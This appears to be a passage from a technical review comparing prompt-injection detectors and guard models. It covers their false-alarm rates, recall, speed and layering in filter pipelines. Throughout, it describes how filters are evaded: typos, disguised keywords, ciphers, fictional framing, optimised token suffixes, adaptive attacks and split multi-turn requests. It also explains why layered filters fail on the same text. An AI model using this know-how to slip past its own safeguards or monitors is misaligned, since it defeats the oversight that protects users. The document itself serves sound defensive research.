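| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 78.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% |
| ProtectAI | 22.2% |
| Deepset | 13.5% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% |

Preventing 81.2% of the successful attacks lowers the attack success rate from 17.6% to 3.3%. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2 lowered it only to 7.5% at a threshold that barely reduced the agent's utility. The operator therefore has to decide how many failed ordinary tasks are acceptable in order to stop more attacks.

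### Harmless text that contains attack words

Detectors learn to associate certain words with attacks, so they also block harmless text that contains those words. For example, the second version of ProtectAI's detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, classified a programmer's question about ignoring a warning as an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the security toolkit LLM Guard can run this detector as its injection scanner.

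To measure this over-blocking, *InjecGuard* introduced a test set called NotInject. The team ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then compared the two ranks:

Δr(w) = R_harmless(w) − R_attack(w)

A word that ranks 50th among the attacks and 5,000th among the harmless prompts has a difference of 4,950, so it becomes a candidate trigger word. A language model and three people with security expertise removed the candidates that had no real connection with attacks. The language model then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and the team checked them by hand.

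The 339 sentences test only how often a detector blocks such text, so a detector that passes everything would get a perfect score. The table therefore also includes results on other harmless texts and on real attacks. Fmops is a small DistilBERT detector, Lakera Guard is a commercial service, and GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 are large language models.

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
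|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 passed only three of the 339 sentences, but trigger words were probably not the only reason. It also blocked 93% of one set of harmless prompts that the team had not selected for such words. The test seems to have counted the "injection" label as a block. Meta intended that label for fetched material, where instructions are out of place. Many of the test sentences are user questions, for which Meta recommends using only the jailbreak score.

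The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI's results. Its detector passed 76.1% of the sentences with one trigger word, but only 47.8% of those with two and 46.0% of those with three. Larger guard models are less sensitive to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate on NotInject rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three for a Granite guard, and from zero to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard.

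### Retraining on harmless sentences

The InjecGuard detector, also a fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, was built to fix this problem. The team first trained a detector on 20 public datasets, plus injections written for formats that were rare in the data, such as tables and log files. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the detector must have learned to associate any token it flagged with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens. The team added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

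This step raised the share of NotInject sentences that the detector passed from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it detected from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new sentences, instead of starting again, raised the NotInject result only to 68.1%. The first round of training had evidently left associations that a little more training couldn't undo.

More sentences reduced false alarms further but also made the detector miss more attacks:

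| Harmless sentences added | NotInject sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 71.1% |

The team chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, so the published results are slightly inflated. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same instructions, so the detector may have learned to recognise that style of harmless sentence.

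*PIDS-Bench* added harmless, attack-like examples to the training data of a DistilBERT and a DeBERTa-v3 detector. This nearly eliminated false alarms on specially written test sentences, but the detectors still blocked many harmless texts about security from public collections. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't solve the problem.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. With F1 kept at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false positive rate on the public security texts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT. These texts were difficult by design, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but a company whose customers often ask about security might see similar rates. The study did not test training on examples from the public collections, which might work better.

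### False alarms in an agent's work

Most text that an agent reads consists of database records, lists and short confirmations from software tools, which look quite different from prompts and articles. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) obtained examples that were certainly harmless by running the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without an attack or a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A third, BIPIA, contains injections in emails, tables and code.

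The table shows seven of the 15 detectors. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs at the default threshold. The last three columns give recall at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input, so the two are evidently the same detector.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
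|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

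The results confirm that Prompt Guard 2 is much better for agents than the first version. However, its recall is well below the 97.5% in Meta's own test, and it missed most attacks on BIPIA. Some BIPIA attacks are only instructions to do an unrelated task or answer in a different style, so they probably fall outside Meta's narrower definition of malicious text.

Liu measured 9.5% recall for the first version on AgentDojo, while Meta found that it prevented 67.6% of successful attacks there. These results aren't directly comparable, because Meta counted attacks that the agents carried out and Liu counted injected texts. Liu also used the broader score for fetched material, which includes the injection label and tends to flag more harmless text, so it needs a very high threshold to reach a 1% false positive rate.

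The NotInject remedy did little to prevent PIGuard's false alarms on this kind of text. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a harmless message that confirmed a password change and contained no instructions. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so testing it on these would not have revealed its 30.1% false-alarm rate on tool outputs.

Liu attributes much of the difference in recall to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its 95.1% recall on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short separate prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs,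 the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on inputs that resemble an agent's.

The detectors that flagged harmless outputs most often in AgentDojo also tended to do so in τ-bench, so an operator can learn something about false alarms from another agent's data. Recall is harder to predict, since the detectors' ranking by recall on BIPIA had almost no relation to their ranking on AgentDojo.

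*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) supports Meta's advice to fine-tune Prompt Guard on an application's own data. Before any further training, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.931 on a new dataset, but its default threshold suited the data badly. Three passes through the new training data fixed most of the problem. The test examples came from the same dataset, so the result shows that the detector can adapt to a known application, but it is little evidence of how the detector would handle a new kind of attack.

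All these tests use fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks, which succeeded over 90% of the time against detectors from ProtectAI, Meta and Google and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The team still considers detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### The 512-token window

Both versions of Prompt Guard read at most 512 tokens at a time, and many web pages and documents are longer. Cutting a text off at the limit would leave the rest unchecked, so Meta recommends splitting it into segments and checking them all. Because the filter blocks the whole text if it flags any segment, longer harmless documents are more likely to cause a false alarm.

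False alarms add up across segments, as they do across the repeated checks in erase-and-check. If each segment independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter blocks a harmless text of 20 segments with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The last column of the table shows the false-alarm rate per segment that would keep the rate for the whole text at 1%.

| Segments | Tokens, up to | Harmless texts blocked at 1% per segment | Rate per segment needed for 1% overall |
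|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 2,560 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 10,240 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 51,200 | 63.4% | 0.01% |

Segments of the same document share a subject and style, so their false alarms are not independent. If they always occurred together, the filter would block only 1% of the 20-segment texts. If independence is not assumed, the filter could block anywhere from 1% to 20% of them.

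The same calculation applies to an agent that reads several tool outputs during a task. Liu's AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. If every task had exactly that number and false alarms were independent, the second version of ProtectAI's detector would have stopped 71% of the tasks and Prompt Guard 1 would have stopped 74%. They actually stopped 69.1% and 53.6%, so assuming independence gave an estimate that was close for ProtectAI's detector but too high for Prompt Guard 1.

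An operator can raise the threshold to reach a false-positive rate of 0.05% per segment, but this lowers recall, and Meta's recall figure of 97.5% applies only at a 1% false-positive rate. Checking a rate as low as 0.05% also takes a lot of data. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless outputs in τ-bench, but if those outputs were independent, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%. At that rate, the filter would block almost 4% of harmless 20-segment texts.

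Splitting can also divide an injection between two segments, so that neither contains enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but adds more checks. If each segment shares half its tokens with the next, a text of 10,240 tokens needs 39 segments instead of 20. The estimate that assumes independent errors rises from 18% to 32%, although overlapping segments are especially likely to produce the same errors. At the speeds Meta measured, checking 39 segments one after another would take 3.6 seconds with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.8 seconds with the smaller one.

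A newer encoder such as ModernBERT, with its window of 8,192 tokens, could read the same document in two pieces, which would leave far fewer chances for a false alarm. But it would have to find a much smaller signal, since a 40-token injection makes up 8% of a 512-token segment and only 0.5% of a full 8,192-token window. Liu's results suggest that a detector would need training on long documents containing short injections to do this well.

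## Encoder filters compared with larger guard models

Small encoders miss reworded attacks, react to single words and lose recall on unfamiliar text. Larger decoder guards show many of the same failures in tests, so the encoders' small size can't fully explain them. On ordinary benchmarks, encoders fine-tuned in 2026 match or beat several much larger guards. It is less clear which kind better withstands deliberate attacks, because the studies that compare them did not attack the filters themselves.

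### Decoder guards on altered text

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 decoder models on 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The models had 1.5 to 9.2 billion parameters, and 13 of them were dedicated guard models. The team altered the prompts with random typos in important words, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled wording.

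The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each of six guards missed. For typos and disguises, a prompt counts as missed if at least one of several altered versions got through. The last column shows the share of safe prompts that were flagged when altered with the kind of typo that caused the most false alarms.

| Guard model | Missed, unaltered | Missed, typos | Missed, disguised keywords | Missed, veiled wording | Safe prompts flagged, typos |
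|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 34% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 26% | 56% | 64% | 51% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3, 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 62% |

With any one kind of typo, the larger Llama Guard missed 6% to 13% of unsafe prompts. An attacker who could try five versions of each prompt would get 20% of them past it. Since the typos were random, a search for the most damaging ones would probably find more failures. Larger size made Llama Guard considerably more robust to typos but helped ShieldGemma less.

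Granite Guardian seems almost immune to typos, but it also flagged many safe prompts that contained them. One measure that accounts for both errors is recall minus the false positive rate, which is zero for a filter that ignores the text. For the kind of typo in the last column, the larger Llama Guard scores 87 − 2 = 85 points, the larger Granite guard 99 − 27 = 72 and the smaller one 100 − 62 = 38. On this measure, the larger Llama Guard was the best of the three at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, even though it missed the most attacks. The Granite guards may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger.

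Most of the guards could not read enciphered prompts at all, although general-purpose language models often can. The 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3 passed every prompt in one encoding and blocked every prompt in another, whether safe or unsafe. An operator could reasonably block all unreadable text, but a simple rule would do that as well as a large model.

Familiarity with published attacks also explains some of the good results. The four Granite guards missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts under a known attack that hides requests in fiction. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the attack but kept its logic, the same guards missed between 29% and 98%, probably because they had learned to recognise the published wording.

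In the most severe test, which assumed white-box access, adding four tokens optimised against each guard raised the miss rates of all 15 models to between 81% and 100%. Having billions of parameters evidently does little to protect a guard from an attacker who has its weights.

The test used only 100 blunt prompts, so failures are more informative than successes. Bassani and Sanchez point out that a guard that did well might still miss subtler requests. They did not check whether a language model behind the guard would have answered the prompts that got through.

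### Public prompts and new ones

A guard's benchmark score can be misleading if its training data included the test prompts or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this in ten decoder guards. The test had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

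Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. However, about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything will be less accurate on the new set even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts in both.

The last two columns of the table give estimated recall on the harmful prompts alone, assuming each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

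| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

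Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large after this correction. The larger Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears, because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Its estimated 22% recall on public prompts is far below the 99% that Bassani and Sanchez measured on unaltered prompts. Most of the harmful public prompts in Young's test were jailbreaks collected from the web, while Bassani and Sanchez used direct requests.

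Contamination may have caused Qwen3Guard's drop, but Young acknowledges that it could also come from the different style of the new prompts, which Young wrote in styles expected to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. One printed example asks which mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good filter should arguably let through.

The test is also a poor guide to how size affects accuracy. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the larger one (59.9% vs. 48.4%), but it blocked 36% of harmless prompts, while the larger one blocked only 3%. Because 64.7% of the prompts were harmful, a filter that blocked everything would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guards. The ShieldGemma results are better evidence that a smaller guard can outperform a larger one. The 2-billion-parameter version caught 44.9% of harmful prompts and the 9-billion-parameter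 version caught 32.2%, with almost the same false positive rate.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, and some of the answers contained the harmful material the guards should have blocked. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% of those from the 5-billion-parameter Granite guard. An encoder with a classification layer cannot fail this way because it outputs only scores.

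The instructions given to a decoder guard can also affect its accuracy. Young tried seven instruction templates with five of the guards. Accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard but ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for the smaller ShieldGemma. An ordinary encoder filter needs no instructions, so it avoids this source of error.

### Encoders and decoders on the same answers

Jeon and colleagues compared encoder filters with larger guard models on answers that language models gave under attack. They fine-tuned the 150-million-parameter and 400-million-parameter versions of Ettin, an encoder from the ModernBERT family. The external test set had 42,899 answers from four language models, which received each question directly and through three kinds of multi-turn attack. Llama Guard 3 and 4 judged the same answers, as did several general-purpose models prompted with instructions from published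 benchmarks.

The paper reports the share of answers each filter flagged, b, along with its precision P and recall r. These are enough to calculate the share of harmful answers in the test, π, and the false positive rate, f:

π = bP / r

f = b(1 − P) / (1 − π)

For the larger encoder, b is 13.4%, P is 30.4% and r is 85.4%, so π is 4.8% and f is 9.8%. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

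| Filter | Harmful answers missed | Precision | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150M | 42.2% | 51.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 65.8% | 44.0% | 2.1% |
| Ettin, 400M | 14.6% | 30.4% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.3% | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with SorryBench instructions | 11.2% | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AILuminate instructions | 20.8% | 74.3% | 1.4% |

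The fairest comparisons are between filters with similar false positive rates. The smaller encoder missed far fewer harmful answers than Llama Guard 4, and the larger encoder missed far fewer than Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o-mini did better than either encoder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well, probably partly because it followed the instructions of AILuminate, the benchmark that supplied most of the test questions.

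The encoders had an advantage over the Llama Guards because their training data included answers to the kinds of attack used in the test, though not to the test questions themselves. The Llama Guards were used as Meta released them. A small filter trained for the expected kinds of attack can evidently beat a general one many times its size, but this comparison can't show which design would be better after the same training.

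The miss rates are uncertain because the test labels describe the prompts, so some of the misses may be refusals that the filter was right to pass. The calculated 4.8% is also hard to reconcile with this labelling. Half of the 200 JailbreakBench questions are harmful, so at least 7% of the 1,400 questions should be labelled harmful. Either the labels differ from the paper's description or some of the reported figures are wrong.

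On a subset of answers where the automated judges largely agreed, the smaller encoder's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.80 and the larger one's from 0.45 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limited performance more than encoder design did. Label noise may well be part of the problem, but selecting answers on which the judges agree also removes the difficult ones.

### Multi-turn attacks

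The three multi-turn attacks split a request across harmless-looking questions, built up to it gradually, or placed it in a harmless setting such as a story. The table gives the share of harmful answers missed for each attack.

| Filter | Direct request | Harmless setting | Gradual approach | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150M | 30.5% | 39.3% | 33.2% | 50.6% |
| Ettin, 400M | 13.2% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
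| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% | 53.1% | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 61.8% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 67.1% |

Both encoders received only the last question and answer of each conversation. Jeon and colleagues attribute the smaller encoder's poor result on split requests to this, but the larger encoder had the same input and missed only 11.6% of those answers, its best result. The last answer in this attack combines the earlier ones, so it contains the harmful content. The larger encoder also flagged almost three times as many answers overall as the smaller one, which accounts for some of its lower miss rate.

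The missing conversation history matters more when harmful content is spread across several messages. A filter of any size that judges each message separately then has nothing to detect. It would have to read the whole conversation, which an encoder with a long context window could do if its training data included whole conversations.

Such training data would need better labels. The seven automated judges that labelled the encoders' training data agreed only slightly more than chance on answers to split requests (a score of 0.095, where 0 is chance). A filter trained on their majority vote therefore learns from largely inconsistent labels for these cases.

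### The same training data for both kinds of filter

Na trained an encoder and a decoder on the same 127,465 conversations, which removed one of the main differences between the two types of model. The encoder, a ModernBERT guard called LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and averaged an F1 of 82.9 on detecting harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. The decoder, GuardReasoner, reasons before giving its verdict. It scored 82.1 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.5 with 3 billion.

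The difference was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Much of this gap may come from the reasoning, as in the tests of Chegini and colleagues, rather than from the decoder design. A decoder that gives its verdict directly would have been a fairer comparison, but Na does not report such a decoder's recall at that rate.

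In a separate experiment, the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score of 81.4 both with and without reasoning. When the reasoning guard regenerated its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, so its verdict usually seems to be fixed before it writes the reasoning.

Na claims only that a small encoder is sufficient for these benchmarks, not that encoders are better in general, because ModernBERT also has newer pretraining than the decoder. The encoder tolerates wrong training labels, which is different from resisting attacks. Na did not repeat that test on the reasoning guard, so the result does not show whether encoders are better in general either.

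### Other encoder guards of 2026

Most encoder filters have a fixed set of labels in their final layer. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, instead put the label names into the input, in front of the text, with a marker token before each one. The encoder processes everything together, so the marker's vector after the last layer, hᵢ, depends on both the label and the text. A small network ψ turns it into a score:

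sᵢ = ψ(hᵢ)

In a single pass, the model can classify a text as safe or unsafe and assign it one of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak types.

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and uses DeBERTaV3 as its encoder. Its average F1 was 87.7 on five sets of prompts and 82.7 on four sets of answers. The best of six decoder guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters scored 89.4 on prompts and 84.1 on answers.

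These scores use a rule that blocks a text if either the safety task or the harm categories flag it as unsafe. Compared with the safety task alone, the rule raised F1 by 3.2 points on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests, but lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation set. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule for its average score on the same benchmarks, so the published results are slightly inflated.

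Inspecting the errors revealed two familiar weaknesses. Alarming words in harmless sentences caused false alarms, and long fictional framing helped harmful requests get through. Many other apparent errors were labelling mistakes in the benchmark. For example, a request to find a hit man was labelled "safe", and some short conversation fragments were labelled "unsafe" although nothing in them was harmful.

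GLiGuard also labels an answer safe whenever it detects a refusal, a rule worth testing against attacks. Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer often changed WildGuard's classification, and GLiGuard's training data come from the same source as WildGuard's. If the phrase also triggers GLiGuard's refusal label, the rule would let the harmful answer through even when the safety task correctly flags it.

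GLiNER Guard, another system with a similar design, did less well against the best decoders. Minko and colleagues report an average F1 of 76.9 for its largest version, compared with 75.3 for Llama Guard 3, 80.9 for WildGuard and 86.4 for YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter decoder. The encoder was weakest on answers in several languages, where it scored 58.9 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2.

A two-stage arrangement recovered some of this loss. The smaller encoder, with 147 million parameters, classified only the cases where its confidence reached a set level and sent the rest to YuFeng-XGuard. The table shows the F1 of this arrangement on the multilingual test.

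| Arrangement | Prompts sent on | F1, prompts | Answers sent on | F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Encoder decides at 0.95 confidence | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Encoder decides at 0.99 confidence | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Even at the stricter setting, F1 on answers was 9 points lower than with the large guard alone. The encoder therefore made many errors with a confidence of at least 0.99, which are the errors an attacker would try to produce.

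Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, fine-tuned a 322-million-parameter encoder for Chinese legal and compliance questions, which often contain alarming words for legitimate reasons. Fine-tuning lowered the share of harmless questions flagged from 35.7% to 0.4% and raised accuracy to 98.9%. But on a general Chinese safety benchmark, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Mixing 458 general examples into the training data raised accuracy on that benchmark to 65.1%, still below the 67.0% that a filter would score by passing everything.

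Using a larger model did not solve this problem. Chen also adapted a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, training only its final layers. It did equally well on compliance questions but reached only 55.1% on the general benchmark, or 64.1% with general training examples added. In both cases, the choice of training examples mattered more than the difference in size.

### Speed and cost

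An encoder's speed advantage is real, but its size depends heavily on the comparison:

| Encoder | Decoder guard | Texts processed at once | Encoder's speed relative to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150M | Llama Guard 4, 12B | 8 | 187 times |
| Ettin, 400M | Llama Guard 4, 12B | 8 | 77 times |
| Ettin, 150M | Llama Guard 4, 12B | 1 | 58 times |
| GLiNER Guard, 145M | WildGuard, 7B | 1 | about 40 times |
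| GLiGuard, 0.3B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | 4 | 16 times |
| GLiGuard, 0.3B | ShieldGemma, 27B | 1 | 3 times |
| GLiNER Guard, 145M | YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 1 | 2.7 times |

A decoder guard's speed depends on the length of its verdict as well as the size of the model. ShieldGemma writes a single word, so its 27-billion-parameter version is faster than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model that writes a longer verdict.

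The ratio of 187 also reflects how Jeon and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4. On a machine with eight GPUs, it processed only 1.1 to 1.3 texts a second, whether they sent one text at a time or 64. The software probably used the GPUs inefficiently. At the measured speeds and the machine's price of $22.03 an hour, checking a million texts would cost about $25 with the smaller encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4, though better software should narrow that gap.

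For reasoning guards, Na estimates the cost ratio from the number of tokens T the guard writes before its verdict and the parameter counts of the decoder and the encoder:

cost ratio ≈ (T + 1) × (decoder parameters / encoder parameters)

The second factor, the ratio of 1.24 billion to 395 million parameters, is 3.1. A chain of 100 tokens gives a total ratio of about 317, and the paper's summary figure is a saving of roughly 100 times. The formula assumes that the decoder processes the whole input again for each token it writes. Decoders normally store the intermediate results, so the saving in arithmetic is smaller. But they must still write the tokens one after another while the user waits.

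A filter that needs less compute makes it more practical to use defences that run the filter many times per prompt. Erase-and-check needs 21 checks per prompt to cover 20 tokens added at the end, and smoothing certificates need thousands of copies of the prompt. An operator without enough compute to run a 12-billion-parameter guard 21 times per prompt may still be able to run an encoder that often.

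### Comparing the two kinds under attack

None of the five encoder studies includes an attack designed against the encoder, and neither of the two decoder studies includes an encoder. Jeon and colleagues attacked the models that wrote the answers, using an attacker model that planned each conversation in advance and received no feedback from the filters. The resulting texts test whether a filter recognises harmful answers, but not how easily an attacker could find a version that it misses.

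Separate tests show that both kinds can fail badly. Optimised additions defeated the decoder guards in most cases, and adaptive attacks got past small prompt-injection detectors from Meta and ProtectAI over 90% of the time. These results don't show whether encoders or decoders are more robust, because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success all differed.

Either type of model could be more robust. Large decoders have more pretraining on unusual spelling, other languages and fiction, which should help them interpret a disguised request. An attacker can't get an encoder to answer a prompt instead of judging it, but can still exploit the links it has learned between words and labels.

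Na's models would be a good starting point for a direct test because the ModernBERT guard and the Llama decoder without reasoning were trained on the same examples, and their F1 scores differ by only 1.5 points. A researcher could set both to a 1% false positive rate on harmless prompts, including some with odd spelling and fictional settings, and then run the same kinds of adaptive attack on each. An attack would count as a success only if the prompt got past the guard and drew a harmful answer from the model it protects.

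The result would depend on whether the attacker gets the same number of attempts or the same computing time against each filter. An equal number of attempts compares how hard the filters are to fool, while equal computing time puts the faster filter at a disadvantage if its weights are public. At the speeds Jeon and colleagues measured, an attacker could try up to 187 wordings on the smaller encoder in the time Llama Guard 4 takes to judge one. A researcher should therefore report results under both limits.

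The test would also need more prompts than Bassani and Sanchez used. If attacks succeeded on 20% of 100 prompts against one filter and 30% of a different 100 against the other, the standard error of that 10-point difference would be about 6 points, too large to establish which filter is more robust. With 500 prompts for each filter, the standard error would be 2.7 points, small enough to make the same difference convincing.

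## Filters and the guarded model in one pipeline

Most tests cover one safety filter at a time, but an attacker usually faces several layers of protection. A harmful answer gets through when the input filter misses the prompt, the model complies and the output filter misses the answer. One layer can catch what another misses, but only if they fail on different texts.

### How failures combine

Let I mean that the input filter misses a harmful prompt, M that the guarded model complies, and O that the output filter misses the answer. Then

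P(harm) = P(I) × P(M | I) × P(O | I, M)

P(M | I) is the model's compliance rate on prompts that have passed the input filter. It can differ greatly from the compliance rate on all harmful prompts, and the same is true of the output filter's miss rate.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If the input filter, the model and the output filter each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, harm gets through in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts. Now suppose that wording that passes the input filter also raises the model's compliance rate to 60% and the output filter's miss rate to 40%. Harm then gets through in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4% of attempts, 24 times as many. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 91% chance in the second.

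Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts are easy and each layer fails on 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer fails on 82% of them. Each layer then fails on 10% of harmful prompts overall. Even if the failures are independent within each group, all three layers fail together on 5.5% of harmful prompts. In general, three layers that each fail on 10% of prompts can have any combined failure rate from zero to 10%, so a developer has to test the whole pipeline.

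Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. As they added layers, they measured the success rate of a sample of prompts that people had written to attack a guarded model. The last column of the table follows from these rates.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Attacks that got past the added layer |
|---|---|---|
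| Model without safety training | about 16% | |
| Model with safety training | about 14% | 88% |
| Input filter added | 2% | 14% |
| Output filter added | 0.5% | 25% |

The output filter let through about a quarter of the attacks that had got past everything else. That may be more than its miss rate on all harmful answers, but the study doesn't report results for the output filter alone, so it doesn't show whether the two filters' errors were linked. The starting rate of 16% is low for an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues think many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the filters.

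### Why layers fail on the same text

Two filters trained on the same examples tend to learn the same links between words and labels, and the same labelling mistakes. Filters built on the same pretrained model share its tokeniser and its gaps in knowledge, even if their fine-tuning data differ. In both cases, if a text gets past the input filter, the guarded model's answer is more likely than usual to get past the output filter.

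The guarded model can often interpret a disguised request that a small filter can't, so the request gets past the filter and the model can still answer it. If the model answers in the same disguised style, the answer is as hard for the output filter to classify as the request was for the input filter.

An attacker who uses a disguise to get past the filters may also receive a poor answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two attacks that hid the request and disguised the answer affected Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that other disguises would reduce accuracy less, and more capable models will probably lose less accuracy.

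Cunningham and colleagues also measured how similarly three classifiers ranked about 7,000 attack exchanges. Two were language models of different sizes, fine-tuned to detect harmful exchanges. The third was a linear probe, a single layer that takes the guarded model's internal vectors as input. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger language model's scores than the two language models' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the larger language model stopped more attacks than averaging the two language models, although the probe takes almost no compute to run.

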